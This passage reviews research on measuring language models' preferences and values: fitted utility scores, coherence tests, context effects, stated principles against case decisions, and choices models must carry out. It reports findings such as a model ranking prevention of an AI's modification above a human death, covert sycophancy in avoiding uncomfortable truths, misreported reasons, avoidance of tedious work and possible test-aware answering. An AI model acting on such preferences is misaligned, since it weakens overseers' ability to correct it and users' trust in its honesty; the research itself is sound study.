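So these models took sides on many of the dilemmas under other conditions, and their averages near 50% did not reflect a balanced view. Reasoning may have produced the preference instead of uncovering it, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the true ones. They recommend publishing the share of same-letter answers beside any average. That share needs a baseline, because an indifferent model would look stuck on one letter in about a third of the dilemmas by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 looked stuck in half of them, which is too close to the baseline to distinguish it from an indifferent model.

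"Position bias" may be the wrong name for this effect, because *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments that traced it to the option labels rather than their order. When the choice was close, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Swapping the outcomes while keeping A first can't show whether a model favours the letter or the place, but the correction to the fitted scores is the same either way.

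### What newer models do

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the basic finding in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using the same procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. Three sets described lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth described political policies. Across the 28 fits, the scores predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst fit predicted 88.9%.

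The claim about scale has held up less well. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list to build 100 ladders, each with seven versions of one outcome that get steadily better or less bad. A ladder might run from protecting a species in one park to protecting it everywhere. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to an unrelated one, such as a horse, it should not switch to the horse when the first outcome improves.

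A ladder passed against an outside option if the model never picked a higher step less often than a lower one. On average, ladders passed 59.5% of these tests, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 99.0% of these direct comparisons right but passed only 41.3% of the ladder tests. It could evidently tell which step was better, but its choices against outside options often didn't follow that order.

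Larger models did not consistently pass more tests. In the GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, the smallest model passed 25.3% of the tests, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did about as well as the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning.

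This doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because Ajayi and colleagues measured something they hadn't. The ladder test is also harsh in that one small dip in seven steps fails a ladder, and lenient in that a model can pass by picking the ladder's outcome every time, without responding to the steps. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate and whose choices changed little from step to step. Still, if coherence generally increased with scale, we'd expect some sign of it here.

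Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of their pairs and used it to predict the rest. Its average AUC on the held-out choices was 91.8% (50% would be guessing), compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. So a fitted score can predict most choices even when the choices break the order of the ladder in two cases out of five.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between the same 50 outcomes with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Trhlik and colleagues found this unsurprising because Mazeika and colleagues had reported that different models agree on the coarsest comparisons, such as preferring saving a life to receiving money, and money to debt. However,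 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. An auditor who used only the plain question would therefore have missed a ranking that would have alarmed one who used only the school essay.

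Exchange rates, the ratios between two outcomes' scores, varied a great deal across the five contexts. Trhlik and colleagues found that for the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts picked at random, the typical shift was smaller, a factor of about 1.55. Some of the largest shifts occurred because one of the scores was close to zero, where a small change in the score can change the ratio greatly. But even the rate between money and a human life, which is less affected by this problem, varied by a factor of 1.89.

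Mazeika and colleagues tested the stability of their scores by translating the prompts, adding typing errors, changing the labels and placing the question among software logs, and the scores stayed much the same. None of these changes gave the model a reason to choose differently, but asking it to write for Reddit might, if it picks whatever suits the post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the contexts changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted.

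### Separating beliefs from preferences

The kayak and the fall in poverty are certain once chosen. Most real decisions have uncertain outcomes, so a choice depends on what the chooser believes as well as what it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by also asking the model what it believes.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient has heart disease, and puts the probability at p. A false alarm happens with probability 1 − p if it says yes, and a miss with probability p if it says no. Saying yes has the lower expected cost when p·c(miss) > (1 − p)·c(false alarm), which is the same as saying that p exceeds the threshold

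p* = c(false alarm)/(c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

A model that starts saying yes when the probability reaches 20% acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. Penalties of 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss, which appear in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), give this threshold. Penalties of 100 and 500 lower it to one in six, or about 17%.

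The diagnosis alone would not show how heavily the model weighs a miss against a false alarm. If the model gives a positive diagnosis to a patient whose risk it estimates at 20%, it must weigh a miss at least four times as heavily as a false alarm. If it estimates the same patient's risk at 60%, it could give that diagnosis while weighing a false alarm somewhat more heavily than a miss.

Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, using the same clinical facts. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models could also defer, which carried its own loss. If the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0.4 for deferring, the best policy is to say no below a probability of 10%, say yes above 60%, and defer in between. The researchers then looked for the losses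 that best explained each model's decisions, using a logistic model like the one behind Bradley-Terry to allow for some randomness. This method can recover only the ratios between losses.

They also asked the models to state their own costs, once for the whole area and once for particular cases. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the probabilities the model gave, implied the decision the model made.

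| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs recovered from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

For three of the four models, the costs recovered from their decisions fit those decisions much better than the costs the models stated. For Llama, the difference is very small because neither set of costs fits well. All four models tended to overstate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, relative to their decisions.

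The comparison slightly favors the recovered costs over the self-reports, since Yamin and colleagues chose those costs to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some areas, which makes their decisions easy to match. But only two ratios were fitted, so the fitting can hardly explain a gap of 58 points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The method assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a way to check this. Among patients to whom a model gave a 30% risk, those it diagnosed as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the others, if the stated risk reflects everything the model knows. If they are ill more often, the model was using information that its stated probability left out, and utilities fitted using that probability will be inaccurate.

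Beliefs and preferences were also hard to change separately. When Yamin and colleagues put a model's own earlier probability into the prompt, its decisions became more consistent, with matches of 85% to 100%. But the recovered costs also changed, and the models acted as if deferring had become more costly, even though the probability should have added no new information. Instructions to use particular costs usually moved the decisions in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough, and sometimes moved them in the wrong direction.

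### Prices and task ratings

A similar calculation can express preferences in money. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models book hotel rooms for a user who relied on them for every decision. The rooms differed in price, floor, view, minibar and a few other features. The researchers fitted a logistic model to 240 choices between two rooms to estimate how much each feature added to a room's score, and included a constant for each option to account for any preference for A or B regardless of the room's features. If a harbour view adds 0.5 to the score and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.25, the language model is willing to pay HK$200 for the view.

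Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable estimates, which were generally higher than those from an earlier survey of human guests. The estimates rose further when the user was on a business trip at the company's expense or had booked expensive rooms before, and fell when the user was a student on a budget. A good assistant ought to adjust in this way, but it means the estimates mix any leanings the model has with its guess about the user. The model was also choosing how to spend the user's money.

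Four smaller models gave no usable estimates. Reusens and colleagues report that these models tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered, and that some of the fits implied a preference for higher prices. The formula still produces a willingness-to-pay estimate in such cases, so an estimate means little unless the researcher also reports how well the logistic model fits.

The answer format also affects the fitted utilities. A small experiment posted online had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between twelve tasks, including five harmful ones, "do nothing" and "do anything you like". In one version the models answered freely, and in the other they had to return one of the two options in a fixed format. With "do nothing" set to zero, every task's Bradley-Terry rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but the sizes often differed substantially. This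 was partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely, while the fixed format recorded a preference regardless. In one such refusal, Haiku denied having any hidden preference between bad options.

### Whether the question creates the order

The main objection to this line of work is that forced choices can produce a ranking even when preferences are weak or absent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could answer that two values were equal or that it depends, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time on questions about general principles.

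The temperature setting can also make a weak preference look strong. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, so if it leans 51 to 49 towards the kayak, it will pick the kayak 20 times out of 20. The ladder and hotel experiments both used this setting. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a lean of 51 to 49 produces roughly that split in the answers, so the objection applies less to their scores.

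Their main reply is that scores fitted to some pairs predict choices on held-out pairs, which would not happen if models filled in arbitrary letters whenever they had no preference. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is hard to explain if the preference order existed only in the A-or-B format.

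The reply counts against the charge that the answers are noise, but it doesn't show what the model is ranking outcomes by. A program that always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and a ranking fitted to enough of its choices would predict nearly all the rest. A model that ranked outcomes by how cheerful they sound, or by its guess at what most people would say, would pass the same tests, probably in seven languages and with typing errors. The model that guessed what people would say would even pass most of the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues make a related point, that philosophers consider such utility representations easy to obtain.

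If a model's choices are coherent, someone who knows its scores can predict fairly reliably which of two outcomes it will pick in the same format and context. Coherence doesn't show that the model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. Samuelson's falling apple minimises an integral without having that as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman, who obtained some of the best fits, found that promising models their highest-ranked outcomes did not make them work any better. Coherence also doesn't make a model's preferences acceptable, since a model that consistently valued lives differently by nationality would be worse than one that did so occasionally.

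Incoherent choices can still follow a general trend. The model with the lowest score on the ladder test, an early version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training, passed only 10.1% of the time, yet a rising curve fit its choices very well. It tended to pick better outcomes more often than worse ones, with many small reversals. This tendency may be enough to predict whether the model will choose a much better outcome over a much worse one, but it isn't a reliable guide to the model's exact trade-off between two similar outcomes.

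## Endorsed principles against decisions in concrete cases

Fitted utilities rank outcomes, such as a fall in poverty or receiving a horse. Researchers also ask models to rank values, such as honesty and privacy, which developers write into documents describing how their models should behave. A model may endorse one order of values when asked about them in general but follow a different order when it decides particular cases.

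One way to compare the principles a model endorses with its decisions is to rank the same values twice. For the first ranking, researchers ask the model which value in each possible pair matters more and count how often each one wins. For the second, they describe dilemmas in which the values conflict, ask the model what it would do, and count each decision as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Other studies replace the paired questions with a questionnaire or a general question about a principle, and compare the answers with decisions in particular cases.

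### Comparing two rankings

Researchers can compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and there are n values, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Suppose an imaginary model ranks five values like this:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in the cases | d | d² |
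|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Care | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Justice | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Honesty accounts for half of that total because squaring gives large moves extra weight.

A correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement when only five values are ranked, because about one random order in six would match the stated order at least this well. Longer lists are more informative because random orders are less likely to produce high correlations. With 16 values, those correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.26. A low ρ is also ambiguous, because noise in either ranking pulls it towards zero even if the model never contradicts itself.

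### A gap in older models

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, took 16 values from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about how their models should behave. They then built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas that put the model in the position of an AI with a particular job. In one, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental drug works, but terminally ill children will die without the drug. If the model reports this, the choice counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. They used the results of 3,000 dilemmas to give each value an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

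The stated rankings came from 1,200 questions asking which of two values is more important to uphold. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas, and that change alone is enough to lower the correlation by 0.25. The two rankings look unrelated, but neither correlation is far enough from zero to show that the models' decisions reverse their stated order.

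Random answers can't fully explain this, because both models were fairly consistent in both halves of the study. Chiu and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the stated rankings, α across five wordings of the question was 0.629 for GPT-4o and 0.550 for Claude. For the dilemmas, α across five settings, such as healthcare and education, was 0.692 for GPT-4o and 0.762 for Claude. The higher values for the dilemmas may partly result from pooling many different dilemmas within each setting.

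A consistent ranking can still measure the wrong thing, because an action in these dilemmas often has several values behind it, and each choice counts for or against all of them at once. If the option that protects privacy is usually also the more cautious one, a cautious model will seem to put privacy first. In one dilemma, an AI that teaches creative writing is told to grade only technique, and finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as a disagreement about care and privacy, but the two models that didn't report it may just have been following their instructions.

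Gu and colleagues, whose definition of a preference deviation compares the principle a model endorses with the one its decision implies, also measured how large the deviations were. They asked 23 general questions in ten paraphrases each, and varied one detail at a time in the cases that went with them. Their simpler measure is the absolute difference between how often the model endorses a principle and how often it follows it. If it endorses a principle in 9 of 10 paraphrases and follows it in 6 of 10 cases, the difference is 0.3. Their other measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies:

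0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

If the frequencies were 6 in 10 and 3 in 10, the absolute difference would still be 0.3, but the KL divergence would be only 0.18. The divergence is higher in the first case because the model started out nearly certain.

The average absolute difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the KL divergences were 0.697 and 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude from the KL figures that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. But both measures use only how often each model gave each answer. A model that states its principles more firmly can also get a higher KL divergence from a shift of the same size.

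Some of the deviations may not be contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve the car when doing so would hit one bystander, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, although the principle the model endorsed didn't cover sacrificing two people. In another set, they asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. A model can answer yes to this question about human behaviour without endorsing that priority.

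### Letting the model answer that it depends

These results all come from older models, and most of the questions forced a choice. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan and colleagues) repeated the comparison with AIRiskDilemmas on 24 models, including newer ones such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3. It compared forced choices with a format that also let the model answer that the options were equal or that it depended. It excluded these neutral answers from the rankings and reported their frequency separately.

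When the researchers forced models to choose in both the general questions and the dilemmas, as Chiu and colleagues had, the correlations between stated rankings and decisions varied widely from model to model. They were much higher when models could answer the general questions neutrally but still had to decide the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Its decisions in the dilemmas hadn't changed, so the increase came entirely from how the researchers measured its stated ranking.

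The likely reason is that a forced choice between two values the model doesn't consistently rank counts as much as a choice it would make in any format. Leaving out the weak comparisons removes noise, but leaves few answers for ranking the values when a model is mostly neutral, as many were on the general questions. If 90% of 1,200 answers are neutral, only 120 remain, an average of 15 for each of the 16 values, since each answer compares two.

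In this format, more capable models had a smaller gap between their stated values and their decisions (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02, among the 16 models with a score on a general index of capabilities). There was no such link when both halves used forced choices, so we can't conclude that newer models would do better on the original test.

When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some small Mistral models were neutral in almost every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal about 70% of the time. This left so few decisions that any ranking based on them was mostly noise, so the low correlations aren't evidence that the models abandoned their principles.

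The neutral answers may even be the most accurate. A model that says whether care or privacy comes first depends on the situation, and then favours care in one case and privacy in another, has described itself correctly. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because 84% of its answers to general questions were neutral. They suspect instead that it learned in training to avoid committing itself. A researcher could test this by asking the model what its answer depends on, changing that feature in a case, and checking whether the decision changes.

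Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values in a system prompt. The prompt instructed the model to always choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. Choices then matched the ranking modestly better for a few models, such as Gemma 3 4B, but worse for many, and consistently worse for the Claude models. The paper cites earlier work in which this kind of prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

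This is weaker evidence of stubborn inconsistency than it seems. The models had mostly said that the order of the values depended on the case, but the prompt told them to apply a strict order every time. They also had to guess which values each action reflected, while the researchers scored them against another model's labels. A model that followed the order could still lose points if it classed reporting a colleague as a matter of justice and the label was truthfulness.

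### How scores and cases affect the gap

The choice of score can make the same results look much better or worse. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 56 values with 132 situations, such as work in India or religion in the United States. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each value in each situation, then offered them two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They used eight versions of the prompt for each part and averaged the answers.

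The paper emphasises F1 scores, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. But the models' stated values and actions disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations. The F1 scores can still be this low because they ignore every combination in which the model agreed with a value and then acted on it. Suppose that out of 100 combinations, a model agrees with the value and acts on it in 75, rejects it in both statement and action in 9, and contradicts itself in 16. It is consistent 84% of the time, but its F1 score is 2·9/(2·9 + 16) = 0.53.

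Part of the match arises because the models agree so often. If a quarter of the answers in each half were "disagree" and the two halves were unrelated, 37.5% of combinations would conflict, so most of these models did much better than chance. Some of the remaining conflicts are doubtful. One model said it disagreed with "social power" at work in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines, which are also ordinary parts of management.

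Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used more realistic dilemmas, based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. They had two models write an action for each of ten basic values, and arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models and 47 people answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, though each person answered only about 110 of the dilemmas. The Pearson correlation between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, which compares scores instead of ranks, was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, that difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

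All ten models chose almost identically in the dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The people differed widely from one another, but their average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. This suggests that the scores partly measure which kinds of action tend to be good advice. For example, one post comes from a parent whose former partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement. A model could choose the meeting because it is more likely to work, regardless of how much the model favors power or benevolence in general.

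A second experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how loosely a value determines an action. When four models were asked to pick the action that best fitted a given value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average. When told to answer as someone who strongly held that value, they picked that action less often. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the value was achievement. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, but an ambitious person doesn't always do the most ambitious thing, so a lower score could also mean more realistic role-play.

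Taubenfeld and colleagues matched self-reports to behavior more carefully. They rewrote questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model gives, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. From these statements they produced 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and could take either of two opposing actions. The models answered in their own words but had to commit to one action, and another model recorded which one. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of the people they asked agreed on what to do, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's tendency.

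All 25 models rated themselves below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. These figures aren't on the same scale, because the second depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote and kept. A model could usually advise people to think first and still favour acting quickly in the cases where people are divided. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem, because they all faced the same scenarios. Even then, a model's self-rating often didn't predict whether its advice would be more or less impulsive than another model's.

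The weak match also appears with other ways of measuring a model's values. Shen et al. (2025) tried several, and all of them correlated only weakly with the actions the model preferred.

### What newer models do

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between models' general answers and their responses to specific cases persists in more recent models. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and compared each model's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire with its responses to 1,440 questions in which values conflicted.

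In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition gained priority for all ten models. Conformity and power lost priority for nine, and universalism, which covers concern for all people and nature, lost it for eight. The average changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 on a six-point scale. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

Random inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, because ten models contradicting themselves at random wouldn't all shift in the same direction. The shared shift could come from the models or from the test. GPT-4o wrote the questions about conflicts and also scored the responses, so if it tended to make tradition sound reasonable, every model would appear to value tradition more.

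The models were also easy to redirect. Telling them to argue for one side of a conflict, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist, moved their scores as expected for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. A dilemma that gives the model a job may unintentionally have a similar effect, since a good monitor and a good teacher should weigh privacy differently.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that, in choices under risk, newer models are less sensitive to irrelevant details of a prompt. Many recent models calculate the average payoff of each option and act on it. Older models did the calculation too, but details of the scenario influenced them more. If the same is true of dilemmas about values, random variation now explains less of the gap between endorsed principles and concrete decisions. Forced questions are still a problem because a stable model can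 give the same arbitrary answer every time.

### Inconsistency, elicitation and context

None of these studies measures exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap. In the older results, the largest part probably comes from elicitation, meaning how researchers ask and score the questions. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give neutral answers to the general questions moved its correlation more than halfway to a perfect match. The models in Shen and colleagues' study also look badly inconsistent by one score and mostly consistent by another.

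Asking the questions in the same conversation can also affect the answers. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each question, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them. Chen, Yu and Hu, in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, instead gave a model questionnaires on privacy, helpfulness to others and data sharing in a single session that kept its history. A close match between answers in such a session could arise because the model can see what it answered earlier.

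Reasonable sensitivity to context explains some of the remaining gap between principles and decisions, and possibly most of it in newer models. A general question leaves out who gets hurt, how badly and what the model's job is, and a sensible decision takes these into account. Gu and colleagues say that sensitivity to context isn't inherently bad. A change in decision is reasonable when the detail that caused it matters to the values in conflict, as the number of bystanders clearly does.

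The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from pairs of cases with the same relevant facts. GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when it answered as Peter and the richer one when it answered as Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's. When asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. It may have been guessing what a typical Kate would want, but even then its explanation was wrong about what changed the choice.

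*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) removed the difference in context by asking for the decision and the reason in the same reply. Small language models, including GPT-5 mini, chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four qualities such as safety and durability, and named the quality that mattered most. The researchers fitted a logistic model to earlier choices to estimate how much each quality counted. The logistic model correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the quality that most influenced its prediction matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time.

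Some of these mismatches come from the method. When the logistic model predicts the wrong choice, its most influential quality favours the option that the language model rejected, so the language model will almost certainly name a different quality. If all the matches occurred where the prediction was right, the language models named the expected quality in about three of every four of those cases (0.610/0.804 = 0.76). The remaining quarter is a reasonable rough estimate of how often these models misreport their reasons in a simple decision, although errors in the fitted weights may account for some of it.

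### Imagined cases

Most of these studies used invented situations. Huang and colleagues based theirs on real posts, but the models weren't advising the people who wrote them. Wang and colleagues' objection to Gu and colleagues, that the model's choices had no consequences for it, therefore applies to all of these studies. When a model chose to report fraud in a clinical trial, for example, no real trial stopped. The studies compare two kinds of answer, and a model that recognised the dilemmas as an ethics test could have given the answers it expected to score well.

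Chiu and colleagues report that a model's ranking of values in the dilemmas still helps predict its behaviour on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios are close to ordinary use, since giving advice is part of an assistant's job, even though the users were invented.

Besides consequences, the dilemmas leave out other parts of an agent's work. They state the conflict in a few sentences and usually offer only two actions, with no chance to check the facts or ask a person. An agent grading a large pile of essays would first have to notice the cry for help, and if it didn't, its ranking of care and privacy would make no difference.

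## Choices the model has to carry out

When a model decides an imaginary dilemma, its choice has no consequences. Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would buy, and they deal with it by making the answers binding. In a typical experiment, each person makes many choices, and the experimenter carries out one picked at random, so a person who names an option she doesn't want may end up with it.

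It is less clear what would make a choice matter to a language model, which has no use for money. Researchers have tried making the model do the work it chooses, having it give up points in a game, and letting it end the conversation. These methods differ in how much the choice has real consequences. A model that picks a list of 160 names has to sort them, but researchers do not delete a model that picks the number 3 in a game where the stated penalty for doing so is deletion.

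### Tedious and creative work

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 choices between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other, and each time did the version it had picked.

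A model might pick short lists only because it avoids long replies. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices on each task:

P(picks the shorter) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·log₂T)),

where T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter version, including any reasoning. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model picks the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative tasks of the same length, the gap is 0.3.

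The models usually picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap grew with capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 (p = 0.01). Among the nine that don't reason, it was 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models picked both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones.

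Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model may also pick a shorter list to reduce its chance of making mistakes. That reason applies mainly to the tedious tasks, since an invented joke about NASA can't be incorrect. The prompt also told models not to show their working, which makes mistakes more likely. A model that chose shorter lists only to avoid mistakes would therefore show the same gap.

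The risk of mistakes doesn't explain the rest of the result well, though. It gives a model no reason to pick the *longer* creative task, as the more capable reasoning models increasingly did. These models can also check their work privately before they answer, which should lower the risk of mistakes in a long list. Scoring the completed lists would help test this explanation. If a model avoids long lists even on tasks where it makes no mistakes, something else about them explains the choice.

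### Questions, jobs and free time

In the second experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, picked the one it would prefer to answer, and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora and fell into nine categories, such as factual lookup and relationship advice, with 20 questions in each. The researchers turned the choices into Elo scores with a Bradley-Terry model that corrected for position bias. An option d points ahead is chosen with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 97% for a 600-point lead. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically more than 600 points.

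The models largely agreed on how they ranked the categories, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They favored explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and all 20 avoided recommending products and making ethical judgments.

To find out what drove the choices, Wang and colleagues also had the models label 514 questions on 15 features. Questions high in "uncomfortable truth", meaning that the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer, scored 310 points lower than similar questions that were low in it. With a gap that size, a model choosing between the two would pick the uncomfortable question only about 14% of the time. For obscene questions, the gap was 463 points.

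The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy, because the model avoids saying something unflattering. A general dislike of unhappy subjects doesn't explain it well, since the models preferred questions with a distressed tone. But every model had to pass over one question in each pair, and doing so left nobody without an answer, so the result doesn't show that a model would soften the truth for a user who asked it only the uncomfortable question. The scores also rely on each model's own labels, and models often disagreed about which questions were uncomfortable. If a model labels a question uncomfortable partly because it is inclined to avoid it, the effect will look larger than it is.

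Nearly every model preferred a tenth category of questions, "leisure", to all nine categories of human ones, often by hundreds of points. To create this category, the researchers told the models to write about anything they wanted, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a Quora question that might have prompted each piece. An essay on mycology, for instance, became a question about what is so special about fungi.

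This could be a preference for certain subjects or for questions written by a language model. The models favoured well-written questions in general, and Llama's questions might suit them better in ways that the labels don't capture. The study's design makes it less likely that Llama's questions were simply better written. The researchers told Llama to imitate the casual, messy style of real Quora users, with random variation in grammar and capitals, and they removed real questions with bad grammar or unclear phrasing.

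Those precautions don't remove the problem. The final set contained 494 questions from Quora and the 20 leisure questions, which were the only machine-written ones. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of authorship from the effect of subject. Researchers could separate them with new questions, by having Llama write some about relationships and product choices and having people write some about memory and fungi. If the models still preferred the leisure subjects, authorship would not be the reason.

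Even then, "leisure" might be too strong a word. The fungi question asks for an explanation of a concept, which was already the models' favourite kind of human question. A model may also pick questions that call for the kind of text it usually writes, because that text is easy to produce. Wang and colleagues argue that the preference is emergent, meaning that developers didn't train for it. They acknowledge that they couldn't test where it came from, because they had no access to the models before assistant training.

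What the models chose to do also depended on the setting. When they could only write, Llama described 336 of their 400 pieces as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. In another test, each model had "some free time" with a terminal and web access, for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models made more tool calls, but some of the weaker ones got confused by the tools and quit early, so the difference partly reflects skill. A question based on a model's essays captures what it does when it can only write, which may differ from what it does when it has a computer.

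The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services scored highest, and real estate tasks scored lowest. Scores correlated less across models than they had for questions, with a median correlation of 0.53. The low scores may be due to some tasks coming with files, which the prompt said the model would receive only "at the time of completion". A model told to begin work at once may have picked the task it could start without them.

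The 300-token cap on these replies kept every model from finishing a job. The models didn't know about the cap and chose as if they would have to finish, so the cap matters less than it would with people, who would notice after a few trials that the work always stopped early.

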